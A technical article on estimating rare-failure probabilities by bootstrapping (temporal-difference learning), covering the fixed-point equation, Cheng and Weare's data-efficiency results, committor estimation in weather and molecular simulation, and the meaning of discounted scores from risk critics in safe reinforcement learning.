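# Bootstrapped estimates of catastrophe probability and how they go wrong

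## Estimating the chance of failure by counting and by bootstrapping

A bootstrapped estimate of catastrophe probability is an estimate of how likely a system is to end in disaster, learned by making the estimates at successive moments agree. Engineers usually estimate failure probabilities by counting instead, running the system many times and dividing the number of failures by the number of runs. Counting works badly when failures are rare, and worse when every failure is a real accident. Bootstrapping avoids much of the wait for failures. If a machine in condition A nearly always passes into condition B, the risk in A cannot differ much from the risk in B, so a learner can correct its estimate for A as soon as the machine moves to B, whether or not a disaster follows. The technique comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequential decisions, and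 its best-known form is temporal-difference (TD) learning.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks in testing autonomous systems: finding failures, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability that a failure will occur. The probability estimate matters for acceptance and certification. Developers can also run a learned function called a risk critic alongside a working agent. It scores states or actions by the risk of later failure, and developers can use the score to block an action or call in a person, so the score needs to be accurate.

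### States, policies and the failure probability

A state is a description of the system at one moment. A policy is the rule, fixed or learned, by which an agent chooses its actions, and an episode is one run from a starting state to an end. The methods below rely on the Markov property, which holds when the current state and action contain everything about the past that helps predict the next state. Whether it holds depends on what the designer includes in the state. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot that has only its current camera image. The robot can be moving at different velocities when it captures two identical images, so the same action can lead to different next states.

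The failure probability $u(s)$ is the chance that the system, starting in state $s$ and following a given policy, ever reaches a state that its designers have defined as failure. It depends on the policy, so a car at a given junction has a different failure probability with a cautious driver than with a reckless one. Physicists and chemists study the same quantity under the name "committor". *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (Du, He and Zhang, 2026) defines it for a chemical reaction as the probability that the system next reaches the product rather than the reactant. In these fields, as in safety engineering, ordinary simulations seldom produce the event being studied.

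A hypothetical plant with four safety barriers can illustrate all the methods. The state is the number of barriers that are down. At each step, another barrier fails with probability 0.1, and the crew restores one with probability 0.9. State 4 is the catastrophe. State 0 is a safe end, where the crew shuts the plant down. The crew's repair routine is the policy, and the probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 already include its effect. The goal is to find the probability of reaching state 4 from each of states 1, 2 and 3.

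### What counting costs

To estimate $u$ by counting, let $f$ equal 1 for an episode that enters a failure state and 0 for one that does not. The Monte Carlo estimate, as Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, write it, is the average of $f$ over $n$ episodes:

$$\hat u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x^{(i)})$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ stands for everything random that happened in episode $i$. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, even if the state description leaves something out.

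Its weakness is noise. A single $f$ has variance $u(1-u)$, so the average over $n$ independent episodes has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{u(1-u)/n}$. An absolute error tells one little here: being off by 0.001 is harmless if the true figure is 0.1 and ruinous if it is 0.001. The useful measure is the relative error $e$, the standard deviation divided by $u$ itself. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{1-u}{u\,e^2}$$

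For small $u$, this means running episodes until about $1/e^2$ failures have occurred, or 100 failures for a relative error of 10%. If the failure probability is one in a million, that takes about 100 million episodes.

In the plant, $u(1)$ is 1/820, about 0.00122, and the formula gives 81,900 episodes from state 1. A tester who stops after 1,000 episodes has roughly a 30% chance of seeing no catastrophe, in which case the estimate is zero. Long episodes also slow the test, since the tester can't score an episode until it ends. Cheng and Weare (2024) treat these two problems together in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, because an event that is rare in time makes each episode long, and an event that is rare in probability makes most episodes uninformative.

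### The fixed-point equation

Bootstrapping starts from a relation that the true probabilities must satisfy. Suppose the system is in a state $s$ that is neither a failure nor a safe end. It must take one step, to some next state $s'$, and by the Markov property its chance of failing from there on is $u(s')$, no matter how it arrived. Averaging over the possible next states gives

$$u(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, u(s')$$

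with $u = 1$ at every failure state and $u = 0$ at every safe end. $P(s' \mid s)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under the policy. This is a Bellman equation, the standard recursion of reinforcement learning, and Bista describes its role as turning a long-term problem into a one-step consistency condition. The amount by which an estimate at one state disagrees with the average of its successors' estimates is the Bellman residual. A set of estimates with no residual anywhere is a fixed point, because an update that pulls each estimate towards its successors leaves it unchanged.

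The estimates depend on actual outcomes only through the known values where episodes end, which are 1 at failure and 0 at the safe end. In all other states, the equation requires only that the estimates be consistent with each other, and a table with the same number in every state would meet that requirement. If every episode eventually reaches failure or the safe end, the equation has exactly one solution, which is the failure probability.

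For the plant the equation becomes three lines:

$$u(1) = 0.1\,u(2)$$
$$u(2) = 0.9\,u(1) + 0.1\,u(3)$$
$$u(3) = 0.9\,u(2) + 0.1$$

The first line gives $u(2) = 10\,u(1)$. Substituting this into the second gives $u(3) = 91\,u(1)$, and the third becomes $91\,u(1) = 9\,u(1) + 0.1$. So $u(1) = 1/820 \approx 0.00122$, $u(2) = 10/820 \approx 0.0122$ and $u(3) = 91/820 \approx 0.111$. Each barrier lost raises the risk by a factor of nine or ten, although the chance of losing the next one stays the same.

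### Learning one step at a time

That calculation used the step probabilities, which a learner does not usually have. TD learning replaces them with observed moves. The learner keeps an estimate $\hat u(s)$ for every state, holds it at 1 for failure and 0 for a safe end, and after each move from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ makes the update

$$\hat u(s_t) \leftarrow \hat u(s_t) + \alpha\,[\hat u(s_{t+1}) - \hat u(s_t)]$$

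The step size $\alpha$ is a small positive number, and the term in brackets is the TD error. "Bootstrapping" here means using the current estimate for the later state as the training target for the earlier one. Textbooks add a reward to this target. The failure probability is the special case in which the only reward is a 1 on entering failure.

Suppose the plant's estimates start at 0, except for the fixed 1 at state 4, and $\alpha = 0.1$. The estimates don't change until the plant first moves from 3 to 4, which raises $\hat u(3)$ to 0.1. The next move from 2 to 3 raises $\hat u(2)$ to 0.01, and the next from 1 to 2 raises $\hat u(1)$ to 0.001. One catastrophe has now raised the estimate for a state three steps away, through moves that may belong to three different episodes, two of which may have ended safely. In counting, an episode that runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 is just another run without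 a failure, but TD learning also uses the near miss. The move from 2 to 3 raises the estimate for state 2 towards the estimate for state 3, and the later move from 2 to 1 lowers it again.

*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) introduced TD methods as a general class and tested them on a random walk of this kind, with seven states and equal odds of stepping left or right. With training sets of only ten walks, every version that bootstrapped estimated the chance of ending on the right more accurately than the version that learned only from final outcomes.

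An intermediate method looks $n$ steps ahead before it bootstraps:

$$\hat u(s_t) \leftarrow \hat u(s_t) + \alpha\,[\hat u(s_{t+n}) - \hat u(s_t)]$$

If the episode ends within those $n$ steps, the actual outcome, 1 or 0, replaces $\hat u(s_{t+n})$. Setting $n = 1$ gives the basic TD update, and setting $n$ longer than any episode gives Monte Carlo estimation. A larger $n$ passes information about a rare failure back to early states sooner, but it also exposes the target to more of the chance events along the way. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes this as a choice between bias and variance, because the Monte Carlo target is unbiased but noisy, while the bootstrapped target is steadier but inherits any error in the later estimate.

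In one case, that inherited error never goes away. Sutton describes a board position that usually leads to defeat, and a second position that always leads to the first but after which, for some reason, the player always wins. TD learning rates the second position as bad because of where it leads, whereas counting rates it correctly. The Markov property fails here because the outcome depends on how the player reached the bad position, and the description of the position omits that. For a risk estimate, the dangerous case is the reverse, in which a state looks ordinary and is usually harmless, except when the system has reached it by one particular path.

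Statisticians use "bootstrap" for a different method, which draws new samples, with replacement, from an existing data set to find out how much an estimate would vary. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses the word in both senses, for TD updates and for gauging the uncertainty of experimental results. An analyst could properly apply the statistical bootstrap to a bootstrapped risk estimate to put an interval around it.

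### Solving the equation from data

TD updates creep towards the fixed point. With a finite set of recorded moves one can go straight there, by a method with the name least-squares TD. For a table of states it has two steps. First, estimate each step probability by its observed frequency,

$$\hat P(s' \mid s) = \frac{\text{observed moves from } s \text{ to } s'}{\text{observed moves from } s}$$

and then solve the fixed-point equation with $\hat P$ in place of $P$. Cheng and Weare also give a version for longer gaps, in which the analyst records where the system stands $\tau$ steps after each starting point and solves the same equation for those $\tau$-step moves. As $\tau$ grows the method turns into counting.

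Solving the equation takes less data because none of the plant's steps is rare. Estimating the 0.1 chance of an upward step with 10% relative error takes $(1-0.1)/(0.1 \times 0.01) = 900$ observed steps from a state, while estimating $u(1)$ directly with the same error takes 81,900 episodes. The two figures are not directly comparable, because $u(1)$ depends on the step probabilities of all three states and their errors combine. With 900 steps from each state, the relative error of $u(1)$ is about 18%. Reducing it to 10% takes about 3,100 steps from each state, or 9,200 in all. The 81,900 episodes contain about 102,000 steps, so solving the equation still needs only about a tenth of the data. Cheng and Weare proved that the gap becomes far wider on longer chains of a suitable kind.

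This advantage holds only if somebody can observe the plant in state 3 often enough, and ordinary runs hardly ever reach that state.

| Starting state | Failure probability | Episodes needed to count it to 10% | Visits to this state per episode begun in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00122 | 81,900 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.0122 | 8,100 | 0.122 |
| 3 | 0.111 | about 800 | 0.0122 |

Collecting 900 steps from state 3 by starting at state 1 and waiting would take about 74,000 episodes, which loses nearly all of the saving. If the data consist only of complete episodes that start in state 1, solving the equation gives exactly the same estimate of $u(1)$ as counting does. Every recorded arrival in a state matches a recorded departure, so everything cancels except the number of catastrophes divided by the number of episodes. The saving appears when the data include more visits to the dangerous states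 than such episodes supply, for instance because a simulator can start there or because other kinds of run pass through them. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) gives a similar general result: the reduction in error relative to direct estimation can be enormous or nonexistent, depending on the structure of the problem. The saving therefore depends heavily on coverage, meaning how well the data include the states and transitions that failures pass through.

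### Beyond a small table

Real systems have too many states for a table. Function approximation computes the estimates with a model, often a neural network, that has fewer parameters than there are states, so changing one estimate changes others. A poor choice of model can make the estimates very wrong. In the plant example, a straight line from 0 at the safe end to 1 at the catastrophe gives state 1 a risk of 25%, about two hundred times the true risk.

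The data are often also off-policy, meaning they were collected under a different policy from the one whose risk is being estimated. If the plant's records came from an earlier crew under whom barriers failed with probability 0.05 per step instead of 0.1, solving the equation from them would give $u(1) = 1/7{,}240$. The present crew's value is nearly nine times higher.

Many systems also multiply the later estimate by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to each further step into the future. This often makes learning more stable, but it also changes what the output means.

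Bootstrapped risk estimates go wrong in four main ways. Selection bias arises when an agent picks the action with the lowest estimated risk, because that estimate is often too low by chance. Divergence can occur when bootstrapping is combined with function approximation and off-policy data, because the updates can push the estimates further and further from any sensible value. Small errors accumulate over a long horizon because each estimate takes on part of the error in the one after it. Finally, calibration, the agreement between estimated probabilities and observed frequencies, can worsen as the policy or its environment changes, until an estimated risk of 5% no longer means that about 5 in 100 cases fail.

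## When bootstrapping measures rare failures from little data

In the four-barrier plant, solving the fixed-point equation took about a tenth as many steps as counting. Cheng and Weare studied how this difference changes as failures become rarer. They proved that, for a broad class of systems, the amount of data needed for counting can grow exponentially with the number of states, while the amount needed for bootstrapping grows no faster than the cube of that number.

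Cheng and Weare use the $\tau$-step version of least-squares TD on a system with $n$ states (from here on, $n$ counts states, not episodes). The analyst collects $M$ short trajectories, each from a state picked at random from a starting distribution $\mu$, and stops a trajectory early if it reaches failure or a safe end. The analyst then replaces the step probabilities in the fixed-point equation with a table of frequencies $\hat S(i,j)$, the share of trajectories from state $i$ that finish in state $j$. No trajectory has to run all the way from ordinary operation to failure. In their main example, the states form a chain, and $u$ is the probability of reaching the far end before the near end.

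### What classical error analysis predicts

In matrix form the true probabilities satisfy $(I-S)u = b$. Here $S$ holds the $\tau$-step probabilities between states in which the system is still running, and $b(i)$ is the chance of failing within $\tau$ steps of state $i$. Solving for $u$ means applying the inverse $(I-S)^{-1}$. Its entries are the expected numbers of visits to each state before the run ends, if someone looks every $\tau$ steps. A system that runs for a very long time makes a great many visits, so the inverse is large. Cheng and Weare prove that its size is at least

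$$\frac{\mathbf{E}[T]}{\tau}$$

where $\mathbf{E}[T]$ is the mean escape time, the average number of steps before the system reaches either end.

Classical perturbation theory uses the size of this inverse as a multiplier on errors in the table. A system that runs for a million steps on average, observed at every step, could then amplify those errors about a million times. The analyst seems to have two bad options: keep $\tau$ short and collect an enormous number of trajectories to make the errors in the table tiny, or make $\tau$ about as long as the escape time, which is close to counting escapes directly.

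If $M_i$ trajectories start in state $i$, the frequency $\hat S(i,j)$ has variance $S(i,j)\,(1-S(i,j))/M_i$, so the sampling error is small when the transition probability is small, and zero when the transition is impossible. The classical analysis correctly covers the worst error of a given size, wherever in the table it falls, but sampling doesn't produce errors like that.

In the plant example, the effect of a 0.001 error in the table depends on which transition it changes. If the error raises the chance of stepping from state 1 to state 2 from 0.1 to 0.101, $u(1)$ rises by about 1%. If it instead adds a 0.001 chance of jumping from state 1 straight to the catastrophe, $u(1)$ nearly doubles, from 0.0012 to 0.0023. But the plant never makes that jump, so no record of it will contain one, and the estimated frequency will be exactly zero.

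Cheng and Weare turn this observation into a bound. For large $M$ the estimate has a variance of about $\sigma_i^2/M$, and

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{u(i)^2} \le \sum_{k}\sum_{\ell \ne k} \frac{S(k,\ell)}{\mu(k)\,Q(k,\ell)^2}$$

where $k$ runs over the states in which the system is still running and $\ell$ over all states. $Q(k,\ell)$ is the probability that the system, starting in $k$, gets to $\ell$ by any route before it returns to $k$ or ends somewhere else. The numerator reflects the noise in one entry of the table. A rare direct jump from $k$ to $\ell$ does little damage if the system also gets there by ordinary steps, because then the risks in the two states can't be very different: $u(k)$ is at least $Q(k,\ell)\,u(\ell)$. The escape time does not appear in the bound at all.

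For the plant, with equal numbers of starts in states 1, 2 and 3 and $\tau = 1$, the sum is 100. Reaching a relative error of 10% should therefore take at most about 10,000 steps, and the exact calculation gave 9,200.

### The theorem and its three assumptions

Cheng and Weare derive a growth rate from this bound under three assumptions about the system and the data. The constants in these assumptions must not depend on $n$.

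- The starts are spread evenly enough. Every state in which the system is still running has a share of at least $\alpha/n$.
- Likely steps connect all the states. After deleting every transition with a probability below $c$, one can still get from any running state to any other state.
- Long jumps are rare. If the shortest route from $i$ to $j$ along likely steps has $d$ steps, the probability of going there directly is at most $C\exp(-\beta d^2)$.

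Under these assumptions

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{u(i)^2} \le \frac{C}{\alpha}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(\ln c)^2}{\beta}\right) n^3$$

The proof is short. A route of $d$ likely steps has a probability of at least $c^d$, so $Q$ is at least $c^d$. Each term of the earlier sum is therefore at most $(n/\alpha)\,C\exp(-\beta d^2 + 2d\ln(1/c))$. The squared term dominates for large $d$, and the exponent never exceeds $(\ln c)^2/\beta$. There are about $n^2$ pairs of states, and each contributes a factor of $n$ because the starts are thinly spread.

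For counting, the same quantity is $(1-u)/u$, and $u$ can shrink exponentially with $n$ even in a system that satisfies all three assumptions. In the model Weare and Dinner (2026) consider in *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data*, the amount of data needed grows at most as the cube of $\ln(1/u)$ for bootstrapping and as $1/u$ for counting. When the risk falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the upper bound for bootstrapping grows by a factor of 8, and the data needed for counting grows by a factor of 1,000.

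However, the constant in front can be large. With $c = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, the exponential factor alone is about 200, so counting may well need less data when failures are only moderately rare. The theorem also covers only the noise from finite data, and it assumes a table of true Markov states and independent trajectories. Merging states that differ introduces a systematic error that more data will not remove and that can accumulate over a long horizon.

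### The chain experiments

In the experiments, the system is in one of $n$ states arranged in a row, and at each step it stays put or moves to a neighbour. It tends to linger in three stretches, one at each end and one in the middle. The time to leave the middle stretch grows exponentially with $n$, but a move to either neighbour always has a probability of at least 13%.

Cheng and Weare ran chains of $n = 20$, 40 and 80 states with evenly spread starts, $\tau = 1$ and $M = 10n^3$, or 80,000 single steps for the shortest chain and 5.1 million for the longest. They repeated each estimate 30,000 times to measure its error. The relative variance, scaled by $M$, grew more slowly than $n^3$ and agreed well with the theory, while for counting it grew exponentially. They estimated the mean escape time in the same way and found the same contrast.

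For the 80-state chain, their formulas give a probability of about 3 in 10 million of reaching the far end from the state next to the near end. Estimating that probability to within 10% by counting outcomes would take around 360 million complete episodes, many of them long. Least-squares TD would need roughly two million single steps for the same accuracy.

They also tried a slower chain of 40 states that moves a fifth as often. Most one-step trajectories in this chain end where they began, so they carry little information. The error was smallest at a lag of about 30 steps and rose back towards the error of counting at longer lags. They compared errors for equal numbers of trajectories, but longer trajectories use more steps, so a shorter lag may be better when each step costs money.

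The method broke down when Cheng and Weare changed only the starts, drawing them from the invariant distribution, which describes where the system spends its time in the long run, instead of spreading them evenly. The error grew exponentially with $n$, and for the 80-state chain there was usually no estimate because the equations had no usable solution. By their formula for the invariant distribution, the expected number of starts in each of that chain's least visited states is less than two out of 5.1 million. Some of these states will nearly always have none, and if they lie between the system and the far end, the table has no data for states that every path to failure must pass through.

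An analyst who cuts a long operating log into short pieces gets starts of roughly this kind, although Cheng and Weare expect somewhat different results because successive pieces of one log are correlated. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) analyses one-step TD updates along a single trajectory. The amount of data needed has one term for noise plus another for the time the trajectory takes to reach the states in question. The paper also proves lower bounds that match both terms up to logarithmic factors, so a better algorithm can't remove the need to wait for the trajectory to reach those states. The same limit applies to a risk critic that learns only from logs of an agent's routine work.

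Someone with a simulator can avoid this problem by starting runs in the dangerous states. Choosing those starts seems to require already knowing the path to failure, so Weare and Dinner recommend beginning with any rough measurement that separates the safe end from failure. The analyst gently steers a few runs through the transition, launches short unsteered runs from points along them, and uses the resulting estimate to place more starts where data are sparse. Only the unsteered runs go into the table, so the steering needs no correction.

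### How many failures the data must contain

Estimating a risk from short trajectories still requires data that include failures. If the table has no recorded move into a failure state, setting $\hat u$ to zero in every state satisfies the equations, so the estimated risk is zero however many near misses the data contain.

Bootstrapping hardly reduces the number of failures needed in the plant. Even if the step probabilities in states 1 and 2 were known exactly, estimating $u(1)$ to within 10% would take about 880 steps from state 3, of which about 88 would end in catastrophe. Counting needs about 100 catastrophes. But they are much quicker to collect from state 3, where one takes ten steps on average, than from state 1, where one takes 820 episodes. The 9,200 evenly spread steps of the earlier calculation would contain about 310 catastrophes, three times as many as counting uses.

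That doesn't matter in a simulator, but it rules the method out for a real plant unless the last step can be learned another way. If engineers could supply the 0.1 chance of catastrophe in state 3 from component tests, about 2,200 recorded steps from each of states 1 and 2 would be enough to estimate the rest. The estimate would then rely almost entirely on near misses, and the data wouldn't need to include any catastrophes.

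The same limit applies to more flexible methods. *Data-driven methods to estimate the committor function in conceptual ocean models* (2023) compared four ways of learning the probability of a transition in simple models of ocean circulation. The motivating case is a possible collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, for which long, computationally demanding simulations may contain no transition. A neural network trained on such data has examples of only one class of outcome, so it can never predict a transition.

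### Pooling across trajectories

The visits to dangerous states can also come from many different situations. Cheikhi and Russo illustrate this with a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page, each of which leads a few visitors to the same checkout page. Suppose each version gets 1,000 visitors, 5% of them click through, and 2% of those buy. Each version then averages one sale, so an estimate based only on its own sales has a relative error of about 100%. TD learning multiplies the version's own click rate, based on 50 clicks, by a purchase rate based on the 5,000 visitors who reached the checkout from all versions, which reduces the error to about 17%. In risk estimation, the web page corresponds to the situation in which an accident sequence starts, and the checkout page to a degraded state that many sequences pass through.

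Cheikhi and Russo show that one number determines the gain. For a starting state $s$ and a later state $s'$, let

$$C(s,s') = \frac{\text{expected visits to } s' \text{ that come after a visit to } s}{\text{expected visits to } s'}$$

In the shop, this fraction is 1/100 for the checkout if all versions attract clicks equally. Its average over the later states gives more weight to states that the system often visits after $s$ and from which the next step is most uncertain. As the data grow, the mean squared error of TD divided by that of counting approaches this average. The average is 1 if every visit to the later states came through $s$, which is why complete episodes from state 1 of the plant gave no saving.

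In a simulated system with 120 layers of five states each and 2,000 trajectories, TD's error was about a fifth of counting's. When estimating the difference between two starting states, TD's error was up to 100 times smaller than counting's. Once two trajectories reach a common state, TD uses the same estimate for the rest of both, so any error in that estimate cancels when one is subtracted from the other. TD may therefore rank two actions by risk fairly reliably even when its estimates of the individual risks are wrong.

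Pooling relies on the Markov property. If visitors from one page design buy more readily at the checkout, the pooled purchase rate is wrong for them. Adding the page version to the state removes this bias, but then no two versions share a state, so pooling no longer reduces the data needed. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how to balance the bias against the need for more data.

Their ratio applies in the limit of large data sets, where even rare states have been visited many times. Mou and Qian (2024), in *Temporal difference learning adapts to incomplete coverage*, study smaller data sets. They assume complete trajectories, so every state in the data has a recorded path to an end and the equations always have a solution. This prevents the breakdown of TD seen in Cheng and Weare's last experiment. They prove that, for a starting state with enough visits, ordinary TD does about as well as counting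 or better, even if most other states never appear in the data. TD may not reach its full advantage until the rare states have also had enough visits, and they prove that no method can do better in the worst case.

In a test on a random network of 100,000 states, TD was already more accurate than counting when most states were still unobserved, and at the largest sample size its mean squared error was about a sixth of counting's. This is reassuring for ordinary quantities such as average cost. But for a one-in-a-million failure, matching counting's accuracy is little help if the sample is too small to contain any failures.

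### Stratospheric warmings and insulin

Forecasting centres run short simulations every week, so climate scientists have a large supply of them. *Revealing the statistics of extreme events hidden in short weather forecast data* (Finkel, Gerber and colleagues, 2022) used this archive to study sudden stratospheric warmings, in which the ring of strong westerly wind around the winter pole breaks down. Mild cases happen in about six winters out of ten. The most extreme cases are too rare to estimate their frequency well from the study's 61 years of reconstructed weather records.

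The archive covered 20 winters, with two batches of ten 46-day forecasts (approximately) each week. That makes roughly 900 years of simulated winter, though the effective amount is smaller because forecasts in a batch start from nearly the same weather. Finkel and colleagues grouped the conditions on each calendar day into clusters by wind speed over the previous five days. They counted moves from one day's clusters to the next day's, then worked backwards from the end of February to get the probability of a breakdown from each cluster. No single forecast covers the 120-day season, so the calculation joins pieces of different forecasts. The results extended to events expected about once in 500 years.

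For moderately rare events, the estimates agreed with the historical record and had much narrower error bars. They also agreed with a simpler method without bootstrapping, which adds up, day by day, the share of forecasts that cross the threshold for the first time. Most of the gain in precision for the overall frequency therefore seems to come from the forecasts themselves. Bootstrapping added a probability for each state of the atmosphere, which the simpler method can't supply. The 500-year figures describe the forecasting model's climate under the conditions of 1996–2015, and no observations exist to check them.

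The savings in molecular simulation are larger. Weare and Dinner describe a study of the insulin dimer, a pair of insulin molecules that must separate before the hormone can bind to its receptor. Earlier, artificially biased simulations provided starting points at different stages of separation. From these points, the researchers ran 5-nanosecond simulations totaling 94 microseconds and estimated that separation takes about 100 milliseconds, a thousand times longer than that total. Older theories give markedly faster separation. Weare and Dinner think the estimates differ because the new method resolves the process in more detail, but a direct simulation long enough to check is not feasible.

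### Neural networks in place of tables

Clusters and tables work less well as the shape of the problem gets more complicated. *Predicting rare events using neural networks and short-trajectory data* (2022) compared a table based on 300 clusters with a neural network trained on short trajectories, using a landscape rolled up like a carpet. As the roll was wound tighter, the neural network stayed accurate, but the table became less accurate because a cluster could then include points from neighbouring turns.

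Weare and Dinner report a test of bootstrapping on a small peptide that flips between a left-handed and a right-handed helix. Estimates from a network trained this way on 6,910 trajectories of 20 nanoseconds agreed very well with counts from 20 trajectories of 5 microseconds. The short trajectories add up to 138 microseconds and the long ones to 100, so the test supports the method's accuracy but doesn't show that it needs less simulation.

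Training can also be slow, because each round of updates moves the estimates only slightly when the system takes a long time to reach either end. Cheng and Weare expect the same of TD learning that updates after every step. A long escape time therefore increases the computing time, even though it doesn't increase the amount of data needed. Newer algorithms reduce that computing time by orders of magnitude. Weare and Dinner also warn that training can become unstable when starting points chosen for good coverage are combined with a network and bootstrapping.

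*Pharos* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the network improve its own coverage by using its current estimate to steer new simulations towards the transition. The training equation corrects for the steering, so old data stay usable. On Trp-cage, a small protein that folds and unfolds, this took 17 to 36 times less simulation than a method that learns from unsteered runs. Both methods bootstrap, so the saving comes from better coverage. Steering saved no simulation on the simplest molecule tested, where the transition is easy to reach.

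In a larger test, on a molecule leaving another molecule's cavity, the network's probabilities had a correlation of 0.94 with those from counting across 335 configurations. But a correlation mostly reflects agreement in the middle of the range, and a risk estimate has to be accurate for probabilities near zero. He and colleagues give two examples from dissolved salt in which the ions are equally far apart but the surrounding water differs. Counting gave probabilities of separation of 0.79 and 0.02, and the network gave 0.81 and 0.08. The network's estimates are good enough to tell the two configurations apart, but the second is four times too high as an estimate of risk.

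## How risk critics are trained and what their output means

A risk critic outputs a score $\hat Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ that an agent considers in a state $s$. Most published critics use a discount factor, which makes the score lower than the failure probability, often by a lot. Some critics estimate a distance instead of a probability.

### The training loop

The critic learns from recorded transitions. Each one holds a state $s$, the action $a$ that the agent took there, the next state $s'$ and a failure flag $c$, which is 1 if $s$ is a failure state and 0 otherwise. For each transition, the training program does four things:

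1. It samples an action $a'$ that the policy might take in $s'$.
2. It computes the target $y = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\bar Q(s',a')$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\bar Q$ is an older copy of the critic.
3. It adjusts the critic's weights to reduce the squared error $(\hat Q(s,a) - y)^2$.
4. It moves the weights of $\bar Q$ a small way towards those of $\hat Q$.

At a failure state, the target is 1. At any other state, it is the discounted score of the next state and action. With $\gamma = 1$, this is the TD update from the plant example with actions added. A single target is noisy because it depends on one sampled next state and action. But the squared error is smallest when the estimate equals the average of its targets, so the critic learns the average in the fixed-point equation.

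The program computes targets from the older copy $\bar Q$ to keep training more stable. If it used the current critic, every adjustment of the weights would also shift the targets. Designers therefore let the copy lag behind, in some systems by moving its weights only 0.5% of the way toward the current critic's at each update.

Once the critic is trained, the designers choose a threshold $\varepsilon$. If an action scores above it, the system either blocks the action and samples another, or hands control to a recovery policy meant to lower the score.

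### SQRL and Recovery RL

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced SQRL, a method that uses a critic of the first kind. A simulated agent first practises an easier task in which failures do no harm, and the critic learns from those failures. The agent then learns a harder task while the critic blocks actions that score above the threshold, 0.1 by default. If every sampled action scores too high, the agent takes the one with the lowest score.

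They tested this on three tasks. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in about 1% of the time. A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second learned to run at 0.4, and it fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as a robot without a critic. A robot hand turning a cube dropped it less often than with any competing method, although an agent without a critic turned it better. Raising the threshold let the navigating agent take more risk. At 0.05 it took the long way round the pits, and at 0.2 it went straight between them.

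These counts are good evidence that the critic could tell dangerous actions from safe ones, but not that an action scored at 0.1 leads to failure one time in ten. The paper's safety proof doesn't show that either, since it bounds only the discounted probability of failure. It also assumes an exact critic and practice data that cover everything the agent meets later.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) used nearly the same critic but added the handover. One policy pursues the task, and a second, trained only to lower the risk score, takes over whenever the first proposes an action that scores above the threshold. A critic needs failures in its training data, so the researchers collected some on purpose. For one navigation task, they steered the agent into the nearest obstacle until 455 of 8,000 recorded transitions contained a violation. For a task in which a robot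 arm pulls a block out from among others without toppling them, 363 of 20,000 transitions contained a violation.

The measure of success was the number of completed tasks divided by the number of violations. Across six simulated tasks, this ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a physical surgical robot avoiding obstacles, it was about 3 times as high, over three runs. Most of the competing methods used an identically trained critic, so the gain comes from the handover and not from more accurate scores.

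In the maze and block tasks, between 83% and 98% of the remaining violations happened after the recovery policy had taken over. The critic had detected the danger, but perhaps too late for the policy to escape it. On the surgical robot, every violation came from an action that the critic had scored as acceptable, so the recovery policy had not taken over.

Both systems also leave some doubt about which policy's risk the score describes. In Recovery RL, the sampled next action $a'$ comes from the combined system, so an action may score low only because the recovery policy is likely to step in, and it could be much more dangerous without that policy. Srinivasan and colleagues meant their critic to estimate risk for the agent with risky actions blocked, but they sampled $a'$ from the agent without blocking because, early in training, the critic had expected most actions to fail and had rejected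 nearly all the useful ones.

Later work kept the loss function and changed other parts of the method. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) extended Recovery RL to robots whose dynamics change, for example when a motor loses power. It trained the critic on records from many variants of an environment so that the critic could adapt quickly to a new variant, using 10 to 100 times less data from it. This cut violations by up to half. Other successors deliberately raise the risk estimates to offset a tendency to underestimate.

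### What discounting does to the score

Let $p_k$ be the probability that the agent, after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following its policy, first fails exactly $k$ steps later. The failure probability and the discounted score are

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_k p_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q_\gamma(s,a) = \sum_k \gamma^k p_k$$

Thananjeyan and colleagues note that the critic's score equals the probability of failure only when $\gamma = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, even a perfectly trained critic gives a score of $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$ to a failure that is certain to happen in 200 steps.

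The discounted score is still a probability, but of a different event. Suppose that after every step the episode continues with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise stops harmlessly. Then $Q_\gamma$ is the probability that the agent fails before this random stop. The stop comes after $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average, which is 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 3.3 for $\gamma = 0.7$.

SQRL used 0.7 on most tasks, and Recovery RL used between 0.5 and 0.85. A failure that is certain to come in $k$ steps exceeds the threshold only if $\gamma^k > \varepsilon$, so the published settings determine how far ahead each system can react to one:

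| System and task | Discount factor | Threshold | Certain failure exceeds the threshold at |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL, lava pits | 0.65 | 0.1 | 5 steps or fewer |
| SQRL, four-legged robot | 0.7 | 0.1 | 6 steps or fewer |
| Recovery RL, maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps or fewer |
| Recovery RL, surgical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps or fewer |
| Recovery RL, block with moving obstacle (one version) | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 steps or fewer |

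The four-legged robot's episodes run for up to 500 steps, but its critic would allow an action that was certain to cause a fall seven steps later.

This can work when a few steps are enough to avoid the failure, because the score rises as the failure gets closer and the system can still step in. A robot near a wall, for example, can usually turn away. It is dangerous in tasks where the agent passes a point of no return long before the failure, because the score then rises only after the failure has become unavoidable.

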